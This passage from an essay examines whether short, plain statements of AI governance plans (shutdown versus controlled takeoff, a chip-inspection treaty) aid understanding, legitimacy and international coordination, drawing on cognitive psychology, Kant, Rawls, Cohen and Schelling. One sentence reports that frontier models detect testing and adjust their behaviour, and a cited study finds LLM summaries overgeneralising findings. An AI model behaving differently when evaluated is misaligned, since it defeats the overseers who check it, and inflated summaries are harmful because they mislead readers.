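Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* cautions against relying on the result because it comes from only 73 people, but other research points in the same direction. Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) reports on a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that linked a little scientific knowledge with overconfidence. Zemla and Corral write that people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane were more confident that they could land one safely themselves, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

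*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that viewers overrate what they have learned partly because people who understand something at one level assume they understand the level below it. Someone who can follow what happens in a video assumes they also know why it happens.

Readers can easily make the same mistake with a plain paragraph about an AI plan. They can follow every sentence of the hundred words on Plan A in the previous section, but they can't tell from those words that the reasons for the timetable are missing. By contrast, a reader who gives up on page three of the full plan knows that they haven't understood it.

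Plain explanations are still useful, because people who can't follow a plan at all have to rely on someone else's opinion of it, and they may pick the wrong person. Trusting oneself more and experts less isn't always a mistake either. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence is close and about what to do if it is, so a voter who defers to them still has to choose which ones. But readers who call a paragraph clear are only reporting how it felt to read, which is poor evidence that they understood the plan.

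### "What is it?" and "How would it work?"

The kind of question people have in mind affects how much they think they understand. Zemla and Corral showed 329 students pictures of 41 devices, from cars to staplers, and asked how well they understood how each one works. Half the students saw whole objects, and the other half saw them with their parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole objects and 4.22 for exposed parts. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for every device except a spray bottle, for which there was almost no difference.

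Zemla and Corral think that people confuse knowing what a device does, or how to operate it, with knowing how its parts make it work. In a second experiment, they replaced the pictures with true-or-false questions, and people who had answered questions about mechanisms rated their understanding of devices lower than those who had answered questions about functions. Zemla and Corral also cite earlier work in which people judged themselves more accurately when asked about how the parts of a ballpoint pen make it work.

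Most short accounts of AI plans show the whole stapler. The invented ten-country treaty in the first section is an example. Its paragraph lists inspections, a training ban and a penalty for cheating, which answers the question "What is it?" A paragraph on how the same treaty would work might go like this:

> Training a very powerful AI takes thousands of special chips working together for months. Only a few factories make these chips, so inspectors can count them and check where they go. A country breaking the ban would have to use chips in buildings that inspectors visit, and the other nine would find out before the training finished and stop selling it chips. Without new chips, its AI would fall behind everyone else's, so its leaders would expect to lose by cheating.

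The second paragraph is just as easy to read but much easier to criticize. Its last sentence is wrong because the other nine countries have frozen their own AI, so a country that cheated and finished its training would be ahead of them even without new chips. A reader might also ask about chips sold before the treaty, or about better training methods that need fewer chips. The penalty sounded reasonable in the first section because nobody had to explain why it would deter anyone.

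"How would it work?" is therefore the stricter question. To answer it, the author has to explain why each party would do its part and what would happen if one didn't, and each of those claims could be false. The author can answer "What is it?" by listing the provisions, and that list can be accurate even if the plan would never work. Explaining how the plan would work also gives readers specific claims to doubt. If they react as the students did to the dismantled stapler, they will also be less sure that they understand the plan, though it is a guess that the stapler result applies to treaties.

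The stricter paragraph, however, leaves out the panel of scientists who decide when the ban ends, which a voter would want to know about. A hundred words is rarely enough both to describe most of a plan's provisions and to explain why a few of them would work.

### When AI writes the paragraph

A clear paragraph explaining a plan used to show that its writer understood the plan. Now an AI chatbot can write a fluent paragraph for any plan, even if the plan has a gap. Suppose an author has never considered why the ten countries would keep their word and asks a chatbot to explain how the treaty would work. The chatbot will probably supply a plausible reason. This improves the plan if the reason is good, but readers can no longer tell from the paragraph whether the author had thought about the problem.

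The plan's author may also be unable to tell whether they understand it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), an essay rather than an experiment, suggests that people partly treat information they can easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge. If so, an author with access to a chatbot could feel that they understand the plan's mechanism because they could easily ask for an explanation.

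The paragraph may also be inaccurate. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts to find conclusions broader than those in the originals. In one case, researchers had found that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option".

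The worst models in the study, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies generally made them overgeneralise more, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 26 to 67 per cent. Anthropic's Claude models did much better, and the conclusions in their summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from those in the originals.

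A summary of an AI plan can go wrong in the same way. It might shorten "The deal would slow the race if inspectors found nearly all the chips" to "The deal slows the race", which is clearer but leaves out the most important condition.

Those models are old now, and later ones make different mistakes. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material that included very long documents and European Union law. Human raters, who didn't know which summaries were which, ranked the human-written summary above a given model's 66 to 90 per cent of the time. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while the GPT and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher for coherence. These gaps are modest, and newer models may have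 closed them, but a summary that reads a little better and is a little less informative could make readers think they know more than they do.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) evaluated AI answers to questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers, while two smaller models made a few such mistakes. All four left out information, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most. The models tended to omit the same information, so asking a second chatbot to check the first one's summary might not reveal what was missing. Short accounts of AI plans usually mislead people by omission too, as the lost conditions in the previous section showed.

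An author who wants to find the gaps in a plan should write out how it would work before asking a chatbot to tidy the prose. Readers who see only the tidied version can't tell whether the author did this, and they are less likely to ask the easier that version is to read.

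## Must the public be able to follow a plan for it to be legitimate?

Readers often overrate how well they understand a short plan, but planners may still owe them one they can follow. People who can't assess the reasons for a plan that will change their lives can't accept or reject it on its merits, and can only live with the results. On this view, people who carry out a plan the public can't follow lack legitimacy, meaning the rightful standing to do so, even if they are popular.

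This argument could support three easily confused demands. A plan is publishable if its backers could reveal it, along with their real reasons, without ruining it. It is understandable if ordinary people could, with some effort, work out what it requires and why. It is short if it fits in a paragraph. A thousand-page treaty in legal language can be publishable without being understandable. A good forty-page guide might make the treaty understandable, but the treaty would still be far too long for the one-paragraph test. A plan that says only "Trust the committee" is short but gives people nothing to assess.

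### Plans that only work in secret

Immanuel Kant proposed a test of political principles in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under this test, an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is "incompatible with publicity", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains. In one of his examples, a large state wants to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. Its rulers can't announce their principle, because the small states would unite against them and other powers would want a share. Kant takes this as a sign that the principle is unjust.

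One version of Parikh's "dominance" plan, in which the United States gets so far ahead in AI that nobody could refuse its terms, looks similar. If the United States intended this, announcing it would give China a strong reason to race harder.

But Kant's test is easiest for the most powerful to pass, since a country already too far ahead for anyone to catch could announce the same intention and lose nothing. The test can also seem to condemn harmless secrets. A police raid on the mafia would fail if the police announced the date, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The usual answer is to publish the general rule and keep the details secret. An AI treaty could state that inspectors may arrive without warning and never reveal when. But Kant doesn't settle how general the published rule may be, and a principle as vague as "use any means that serve a legitimate goal" would be easy to publish.

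None of this requires a plan to be short. Kant had an ideal, rational public in mind, and such a public could presumably follow a three-hundred-page treaty. The philosopher David Luban suggests that if publicity would wreck a plan, this counts against the plan only when people would have morally good reasons to wreck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this that if people would distrust a doctrine merely because they prefer simple ones, their distrust hardly bears on whether the doctrine is just.

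The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet. He was a utilitarian, which means he thought the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In his view, a few well-chosen lies might do good, but if everyone learned that lying was sometimes fine, people would become less reluctant to lie. He also worried that utilitarian calculations were too complicated for most people to handle safely.

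Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He was criticizing an elite that runs a society on principles it hides from everyone else. The objection stands even if the elite calculates correctly, because the people it rules never get the chance to disagree. Philosophers still disagree about whether moral rules must be fit for everyone to know and teach. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), Brad Hooker defends that requirement against an attack by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer.

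ControlAI's "public" criterion forbids playing down the risk of extinction in front of ministers. People who do this come close to Government House utilitarianism, in which an elite hides its real reasoning from the people it governs. They could correct this by being honest, however long the explanation has to be.

### Reasons that citizens can assess

The American political philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that people who use political power should justify it with reasons that other citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. A Christian who opposes legal abortion, for example, should offer reasons that don't depend on being a Christian. On the most basic political questions, Rawls wanted the reasoning to rest, as far as possible, on "plain truths" widely accepted by citizens or available to them, rather than on elaborate economic theories that are still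 in dispute.

Rawls's "plain truths" condition rules out controversial claims, but it doesn't require a short explanation. A tax code thousands of pages long can meet it if the code rests entirely on accepted facts, while "God forbids superintelligence" fails because the claim is controversial.

AI plans have trouble meeting this condition because many of the relevant forecasts are disputed. Plan A's timetable depends on guesses about how many chips the inspectors would miss. Carrying on as now depends on an equally disputed guess, that superintelligence is a long way off or will be easy to control. If officials could never rely on a disputed forecast, they couldn't justify either course. But they can point out that informed people disagree about whether the danger is real, which anyone can check. Voters can follow an argument about how to act given that disagreement without deciding who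 is right.

Rawls also held that the rules themselves must meet a publicity condition, which requires that people can know the rules they live under and the reasons for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks his version into parts. The rules must still work when everybody knows them and knows that everybody else does. People must be able to find out what the rules require of them. They must also be able to see whether others are broadly complying, as they can with littering by looking at the streets.

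Rawls used this condition to decide what a fair society should distribute. He rejected principles for distributing welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them, because nobody can measure it accurately enough, whereas rights and income are easier to see.

His defenders give several reasons for the condition. People can't freely identify with constraints they don't know about. Citizens who can't see one another's contributions miss something valuable about acting together, like musicians in an orchestra who can't hear the other players. People are more likely to support institutions they can see are just. These are good reasons to make a plan understandable, and they apply to a forty-page guide as well as to a paragraph.

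### Can a principle be right if nobody can check it?

A dispute about pay made it clearer how much the publicity condition excludes. Rawls allowed inequalities that benefit the worst-off. Suppose a surgeon would rather paint, and will operate full time only for a very high salary. Her patients include the poorest people in the country, so Rawls's principle seems to allow the salary.

G. A. Cohen objected that she could do the same work for ordinary pay, and the money saved could go to the poor. He concluded that a just society needs an ethos as well as fair institutions. By this he meant a shared habit of conscience that leads people to think of the worst-off when they choose jobs and bargain over wages. He allowed exceptions for especially burdensome work and for a reasonable amount of self-interest.

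Andrew Williams replied in 1998 that an ethos like this can't be a principle of justice. He starts from the publicity condition, under which principles of justice have to give people a common standard for judging one another's conduct. To judge the surgeon by Cohen's ethos, her neighbours would have to know which of the jobs open to her would help the worst-off most, how much of a burden she finds surgery, and whether her wish to paint falls within the permitted amount of self-interest. They can't find this out, and she may not know it herself. So people would often lack what Williams calls "a sufficiently precise public standard" for criticising or defending her, whereas anyone can look up a tax rate.

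In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), Cohen answered with cases in which people accept a demand of justice that they can't check. A husband says his back hurts too much to do the washing-up. To know whether he is doing his fair share, his wife would have to know how bad the pain is and compare everything else each of them does. Justice plainly still applies to housework. In wartime Britain, people had to "do their bit", although nobody could have said exactly how much that was, and some couldn't tell whether they were doing enough. Cohen thought it was sufficient for people across society to make a reasonably effective effort in good faith.

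Cohen also separated what justice is from the rules a society should adopt. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* (2009) explains that he accepted that publicity matters when people choose rules to live by, but denied that people can use it to work out what justice is. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, he thought political philosophers should work out what to believe about justice, even if the answer doesn't change what anyone does. Mason (2012) traces the disagreement between Cohen and Rawls to their different ideas of what principles of justice are for.

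A plan for AI is about what to do, so Cohen's distinction is a weak defence of a plan that nobody can check. The principle that no company should impose a one-in-a-hundred risk of death on everyone else may be true even if nobody can measure the risk. But inspectors can't enforce that principle in a data centre, where they need a rule about something they can count.

Good faith is also less reassuring here than in Cohen's examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests on Rawls's behalf that good faith may be enough when the burden of complying is small compared with the benefits. As the burden grows, people need to know exactly what they owe and whether others are doing their share, or cheats will exploit them. The suggestion doesn't settle what to do when the burden and the benefits are both enormous, as they would be in an AI treaty. But there is a strong reason to insist on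 verification, because one country that secretly built superintelligence could defeat the treaty's purpose, which no single household could have done to the war effort by shirking in 1940.

Uncertainty about what others are doing doesn't excuse people from every duty. *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) defends the view that some duties of justice bind people only if others do their part, but adds that not all duties work this way, because people also owe some duties to third parties. An AI company that promises to stop as soon as its rivals do is appealing to reciprocity. If it also has a duty not to endanger bystanders, it may have to stop before its rivals do.

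Making a principle checkable usually makes it longer. *Gender, Social Justice and Publicity* argues that defenders of Cohen's ethos could restate it as more precise rules that would satisfy Williams. Replacing "do your bit" with a rule that set out how many hours of civil defence work each adult owed, with exemptions for illness and night shifts, would take a page. Similarly, "don't build dangerous AI" is too vague for an inspector to apply, while the MIRI researchers' limit of 10²⁴ operations is checkable only with definitions, chip counts and a method for adding up computing time.

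So the most demanding form of the publicity condition counts against limiting a plan to a single paragraph. The condition may also be weaker than Williams hoped. *Publicity and Egalitarian Justice* casts doubt on whether Rawls's reasons for publicity could support a condition strict enough to exclude Cohen's view. Those reasons would give even less support to a word limit.

### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

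*Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015) describes Thomas Christiano's middle position between leaving everything to experts and expecting every voter to master the details. In his view, law and economics are too complicated for most citizens to grasp, not because they lack talent but because they have jobs, and understanding public policy is a full-time job too. Citizens can still be in the "driver's seat" if they choose society's basic aims and experts work out how to achieve them. They mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and campaign groups have put together, and they keep some watch on whether officials and experts are pursuing what they chose.

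Expert knowledge reaches citizens through chains of people who partly understand one another. An economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains what they can to a politician or a good journalist, who explains it to the public, so nobody has to understand everything. On AI, the chain might begin with an engineer who can tell a training run from ordinary computing. Axios's three-word version of Plan A shows how much can be lost at the last link, so it helps to have rival experts and several chains.

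The division of labour, in which the public wants safety and prosperity and the scientists work out how to get them, is harder to apply to AI than it sounds. In the invented ten-country treaty, a panel of scientists decides when today's best AI is safe. Suppose the panel estimates that allowing the next system now carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 8 million deaths on average. Waiting five years would cut the risk to one in ten thousand, or 0.8 million deaths on average. But the new system would also find treatments that save a million lives a year, so 5 million people it could have saved would die during the wait.

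On these made-up numbers, waiting saves 7.2 million lives on average and loses 5 million. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than the same number of separate deaths will easily choose to wait, but someone whose daughter has cancer may find it just as easy to choose not to. The scientists' training doesn't equip them to say who is right.

Christiano counts trade-offs between values among the aims, so on his account citizens should choose the acceptable level of risk. Experts should estimate the risk. A plan that lets a panel decide when AI is "safe" gives the panel both jobs, and voters can object to that without knowing any computer science. The plain paragraph on the MIRI treaty has the same problem. It ends with a ban that lasts until scientists know how to build such AI safely, which sounds like a technical matter but includes a choice about how much risk to accept.

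Disagreement among the experts makes the division harder to draw. If half the panel put the risk at one in a thousand and the other half at one in twenty, the plan needs a rule for deciding whether development resumes. Requiring a simple majority would let development resume much more easily than requiring nine votes out of ten. Because the voting rule largely determines how cautious the plan is, citizens have a strong claim to choose it, whether at elections or through citizens' panels.

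Planners can therefore use Christiano's position to decide what a public account should contain. Voters need to know how much risk the plan accepts, what they would give up to reduce it, who estimates it and what happens when the estimates conflict. They can leave the chip definitions to others. A careful writer might fit all this, but little else, into one paragraph.

Whoever writes that paragraph has a lot of influence. Ivanković cites evidence that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. They may vote one way on "a 99 per cent chance that everyone survives" and another on "a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies". Experts could let citizens choose but steer their choice through the wording, and readers of a single paragraph would see only one wording. Citizens can also misjudge what their own values require. The article gives the example of a Muslim patient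 who refuses an intravenous drip because he wrongly believes it would break his fast.

### What experts do when they have to explain everything

Making experts explain themselves can also do harm. The philosopher Onora O'Neill worried that they would invent reasons for public consumption. Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that the harm can go further and change what experts do, because those who must justify every decision to laypeople will be tempted to do only what laypeople can readily understand.

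One of Nguyen's examples is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors and long relied heavily on how little each one spent on overhead. Donors could understand this measure at once, and it seemed sensible, but charities competing for better ratings cut their staff and offices until they did their work less well.

Something similar could happen to AI inspections. A limit on the number of chips is easy to defend to voters, but an experienced inspector's sense that a data centre's electricity use looks wrong is harder, even if it is the better guide. A treaty that let inspectors act only on grounds that fit in a plain paragraph might prevent its best inspectors from using some of their skill.

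Nguyen still accepts that openness exposes bias and corruption and may be essential when the stakes are high. The people who run an AI treaty would have enormous power and many chances to abuse it. But openness doesn't always have to be aimed at the general public. When an economist puts raw spreadsheets online, hardly anyone can use them except other economists, who may be the best people to catch a mistake. Having independent experts inspect the technical parts of a plan may protect the public better than a simple explanation would.

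### When the reasons belong to an AI

Some plans eventually involve decisions that no human expert can explain either. In Plan A's ending, governments give trusted AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rawls's public reason depends on citizens being able to follow the justifications they receive. They couldn't follow the reasoning of a system far more capable than any human, however honestly it tried to explain.

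Rost, following the philosopher David Estlund, argues that knowing best wouldn't give the system a right to rule. It might still be legitimate on Joseph Raz's account of authority if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They wouldn't have to understand how it reaches its decisions, but they would have to be able to judge its record, much as people can judge doctors by how often their patients recover.

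Such a record would be hard to build for the most important decisions. Ten years of AI control without a nuclear war would be weak evidence, since humans have gone eight decades without one. And the decision to allow superintelligence may be impossible to repeat.

Publishing more doesn't always help. It would help in the simplest case in Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which is COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS predicts about as well as untrained volunteers, and its workings are obscure mainly because they are a trade secret, so any competent statistician could check them if the company published them. But recent frontier models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to their internal numbers and training records isn't enough to check them.

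Planners can still meet a more modest demand, which is that voters be able to follow the human reasons for trusting the AI, even if they never follow its reasoning. Voters can ask what evidence would justify handing over a power, who may approve the transfer and how people could take the power back. If nobody could take it back, voters should learn that before they agree.

### Rulebooks and the right to object

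In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (July 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a different sense, to mean a widespread belief among people subject to a power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. A system can work well without people believing this. Social media, for example, gave people far more ways to speak and be heard, but many still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules.

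People's belief that a plan is legitimate doesn't prove that it is. Abiri reports survey research in China in which legal forms alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made people see even online censorship as more legitimate. A clear, official-looking paragraph could likewise make a bad AI plan seem more legitimate.

Abiri proposes three principles for earning that belief. One, "integration", means making the rules in institutions that people already accept as representing them. Another, "familiarity", means explaining rules and reasons in forms people know how to use. He recommends plain-language rulebooks with stable terms, a public log of changes, and short statements of reasons for important changes. The general public would get concise summaries, with links to more detail for campaigners and researchers.

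The third principle, "contestation", means that people can challenge a decision, get an impartial review within a fixed time, and have the decision corrected if they are right. Suppose treaty inspectors shut down a hospital's computers because they mistake medical research for a banned training run. Even if the hospital's director understands the rule, she still needs somewhere to appeal and a reviewer who can see the inspectors' evidence and overrule them.

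The MIRI treaty shows why public understanding isn't enough to make a plan legitimate. A Brazilian could read and understand all fifteen articles and still have no effective say, because the United States and China control the Council that runs the treaty. Plainer wording would only make this easier to see. Integration is especially difficult for a worldwide plan because no institution represents the whole world as a parliament can represent a country. Abiri doubts that a single global settlement would be recognized everywhere, and suggests that countries could add their own rules to a common set.

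### The best moral case for a short plan

Ordinary people can follow long explanations if they have time. Jurors sit through fraud trials that last for months, and few people would think their verdicts more legitimate if the prosecutor had limited the case to one paragraph. But jurors are required to give up that time, and most voters never will. Someone who works two jobs and looks after a parent can't spend a weekend reading a treaty. If only people with free weekends can assess a plan, the others don't have an equal say in it.

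This is a good argument for a short summary because it rests on fairness to busy people rather than suspicion of long documents. It doesn't justify rejecting every plan that needs a longer explanation. A brief, honest summary at the top of a long plan would serve a busy voter better than a simpler plan that left out the appeals process to save space. She should be able to find out in ten minutes what risk she would be accepting and where she could object, and then decide whether to read the rest.

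## Are plainly stated plans easier to agree on and support?

Besides being fair to busy voters, a plan that everyone can state in a sentence may be easier to agree on and support. Governments have to agree on a plan before it can start, and voters have to put up with it for years.

### "Everyone just stop"

In 2025 Raemon, who writes online about AI risk, used this idea to defend a shutdown as an alternative to a controlled takeoff. Raemon first noted that both plans require governments to gather the world's advanced chips in places where inspectors can watch them. Most of the chips are fairly easy to find because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, they sit in giant data centres that use whole power plants' worth of electricity. Persuading rival governments and very rich companies to give up control of them is much harder. Leaders would do it only if they took AI far more seriously than they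 do now, and by then they might be willing to go further. So Raemon doubts that a controlled takeoff is any more politically realistic than a shutdown.

The plans differ once the chips are under guard. A shutdown forbids all large training runs. In a controlled takeoff, officials have to keep deciding which training runs are safe, or at least safer than others, while experts disagree about how to tell. Officials also have to keep the companies they regulate from gaining influence over them. Raemon fears a bureaucracy that knows nothing about AI and hands out permits as favours. On this view, a shutdown should be compared with a controlled takeoff that works, since it would be easy to end up with something that only looks like one.

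Raemon concluded that "everyone just stop" is easier to coordinate around than an agreement to slow down and work on alignment with current techniques. In other words, it is a better focal point, an option that parties settle on because each expects the others to find it obvious.

Raemon admitted that a shutdown needs some fine distinctions too. If the treaty bans research as well as training, someone has to decide whether the ban covers interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI systems. Researchers who use it to learn why a model makes mistakes may also learn how to build a better one. But if an official misjudges a research project under a shutdown, the ban on large training runs still applies, while there may be no such safeguard if an official misjudges a training run in a controlled takeoff.

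Requiring fewer judgement calls would be an advantage of a shutdown even if only one government were involved, because officials would have fewer chances to make a bad decision. The separate argument about focal points concerns how rivals reach agreement, and economists have been testing claims like it since the 1950s.

### The only house on the map

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too. They will probably find each other if one place seems obvious to both.

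He tried puzzles like this on small, informal samples. When he asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York City, a majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. He also gave people maps and asked where they would go to find a partner who had the same map. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

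A crossroads is no harder to understand than a house, but the house was easier to agree on because there was only one house and there were several crossroads. "Stop" has a similar advantage over "slow down", because each government may have a different speed in mind when it hears "slow down".

Schelling gave a real example from the Second World War, when the armies in Europe did not use poison gas against each other. They could have limited gas to use against soldiers, use by defenders, or use after a warning, and some of those limits might have been sensible. But "no gas" was "simple and unambiguous", whereas each side could only have guessed which of the other limits its enemy would accept.

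Another of his puzzles suggests that people might fall back on a cruder rule when a plan is complicated. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 have to pay $25 in tax between them, and each must write down a share without talking to the other. Most split the bill in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people split it equally instead. The extra facts could have supported a fairer division, but they suggested too many different splits for people to settle on one.

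If a plan raises the permitted level of AI in steps and governments can't agree on which step they have reached, they may fall back on something cruder that none of the planners wanted, such as each country deciding for itself.

The people in these puzzles couldn't talk to each other the way diplomats can, but Schelling thought focal points also had some force in open bargaining, because a side that gives ground needs an obvious place to stop. Someone who demands 60 per cent and retreats to 50 can hold firm there. If they retreat to 49, the other side will expect them to keep conceding.

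This is a problem for a shutdown, because a treaty can't just tell everyone to stop. A ban on all training would cover spam filters, so the treaty needs a limit, and the MIRI researchers chose 10²⁴ operations. That is a round number, but training with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would be much the same kind of activity. If a government asked to go slightly over the limit to train a model that designs cancer drugs, the others couldn't reply that it was crossing from one kind of activity to another, as they could if it wanted to use a little poison gas. "Everyone just stop" is an excellent focal point for a campaign, but the negotiators would be arguing about a limit that is much more like 49 per cent, with little to set it apart from the numbers around it.

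### How a bright line wears away

In *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling looked back on six decades in which nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war. By about 1960 engineers could make nuclear bombs less powerful than the largest conventional ones, but people still treated them as a different kind of weapon. Opponents of the neutron bomb, which kills with radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings, argued that armies would be tempted to use it, and that this would make them less reluctant to use other nuclear weapons.

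Governments sometimes respected such lines with surprising care. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

But a government that dislikes a line can gradually weaken it. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false and wanted to remove the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Schelling describes how someone like Dulles might first get around a barrier when it hardly matters, so that it won't be in the way later when it does. Similarly, a country that wanted to escape an AI shutdown could start by asking to exempt weather forecasting.

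A country could also hide breaking a limit on AI training more easily than crossing the nuclear line, because training can happen out of sight inside a building, while the use of an atomic bomb is obvious. A focal point may help governments agree on a limit, but they would still need inspectors to check whether others were keeping to it.

### When the obvious option suits one side

Focal points needn't be fair. In one version of Schelling's map puzzle, two people who dislike walking have parachuted into the area. They still meet at the only house, even if one lands near it and the other has to walk much farther. A shutdown likewise stops everyone where they are. If American companies are ahead when the shutdown begins, China has to accept second place for as long as it lasts, and the Americans give up most of what their lead would have earned them.

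Later experiments suggest that inequality of this kind makes coordination much harder. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had people play coordination games in which some options had more noticeable labels than others. Players often coordinated on the noticeable label when the payoffs were equal, but when the payoffs were even slightly unequal, the label lost much of its effect and players often failed to coordinate.

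There are hints of this in Schelling's own small samples. When people had to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two people drawn at random from that group would match about 76 per cent of the time. He then changed the prizes so that one player got $3 and the other $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails. Of the 22 people in each role, 16 in the first and 15 in the second chose heads, so a random pair would match only about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed coins.

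Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes helped people coordinate when the payoffs were equal but made no difference when the payoffs were unequal. An AI treaty might decide whether everyone lives, but those high stakes may not help people coordinate on one.

These were one-off games between people who couldn't negotiate. Governments can negotiate compensation for whoever does worse under the obvious option, perhaps by guaranteeing China access to American AI models or letting American companies keep selling their existing models. But each concession makes the treaty longer, so a plan simple enough for everyone to recognise may need complicated additions before everyone will sign it.

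### What if the halt ends early?

Some people who would like a shutdown still favour a controlled takeoff, because they expect governments to cheat. Many powerful politicians are over fifty, and they might support a halt in public while privately hoping that superintelligence would cure the diseases likely to kill them, or fearing that a rival would get it first. A treaty could then stop private companies while secret government projects carried on.

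Raemon replied that governments could cheat on a controlled takeoff just as easily, so the threat of cheating is no reason to prefer a controlled takeoff. This is only partly right, because a government with an official AI project has less reason to start a secret one, and a hidden data centre is more valuable to a country when everyone else has stopped than when everyone else is moving ahead. But a controlled takeoff leaves governments with more powerful AI and more chips in use, so a country that quits the agreement is closer to building something dangerous.

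Another worry is that researchers would learn little during a halt. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, and offers the years before 2020 as evidence. Until OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. This evidence applies less to a halt now than to one in 2015, because researchers would still have today's models, which are far more capable than GPT-3 and which people could go on using under the MIRI researchers' treaty. But researchers would lose the chance to study the next generation, which may fail in new ways.

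Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, brought these worries together in 2026. He compared Plan A with a shutdown lasting at least three to five years, after which the world would build superintelligence more slowly than Plan A proposes. He considers such a shutdown a big improvement on most alternatives but worse than Plan A, mainly because international deals decay. He estimates, with wide uncertainty, a roughly 35 to 40 per cent chance that a deal would collapse or become badly impaired within five years.

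If the deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would have given the world three years of alignment research by steadily better AI systems, while a shutdown would have given it the same amount of time but much less research. Lifland also guesses that a shutdown is more likely to collapse than Plan A, because better AI could help build technology that holds a deal together, though he isn't confident about this.

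He grants that simplicity has value. The first phase of a shutdown is simpler than Plan A, so it is harder to get wrong. Plan A also carries a greater risk that officials will misjudge the danger and let AI advance too fast. If deals hardly ever decayed, he would consider the two plans close in value and the shutdown possibly better.

So a lot depends on how long a deal can last. The middle of Lifland's range is a 37.5 per cent risk every five years. If that risk never changes, the thirty-year halt that some supporters want would have about a 6 per cent chance of surviving in good order (0.625⁶). Plan A needs ten years from the signing of the deal to superintelligence, and its chance of getting through them would be only about 39 per cent.

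The risk would probably change, though nobody knows in which direction. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" without the use of a nuclear weapon, and Schelling thought that those years had themselves become a reason not to use one. A halt on AI might likewise become more secure as people got used to it, or it might become less secure each year as chips improved and smaller, better-hidden data centres became dangerous.

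Supporters of a shutdown also reply that Plan A's extra research may not be worth having. If the hard part of alignment is careful conceptual reasoning that AI is bad at, then three years of help from better AI won't solve it, and the world will have built far more dangerous systems to get that help. This disagreement is about how alignment research works, so stating the plans more plainly would not settle it.

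### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear arms race was complicated, but Americans campaigned to halt it with a proposal that a canvasser could explain on a doorstep. The proposal, known as the freeze, came from a short document called the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which the defence researcher Randall Forsberg wrote in 1980. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them.

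The proposal for a nuclear freeze drew very wide support. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched to Central Park in New York to demand an end to the arms race. That year ten states voted on advisory measures in favour of a freeze, and all but Arizona approved them. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

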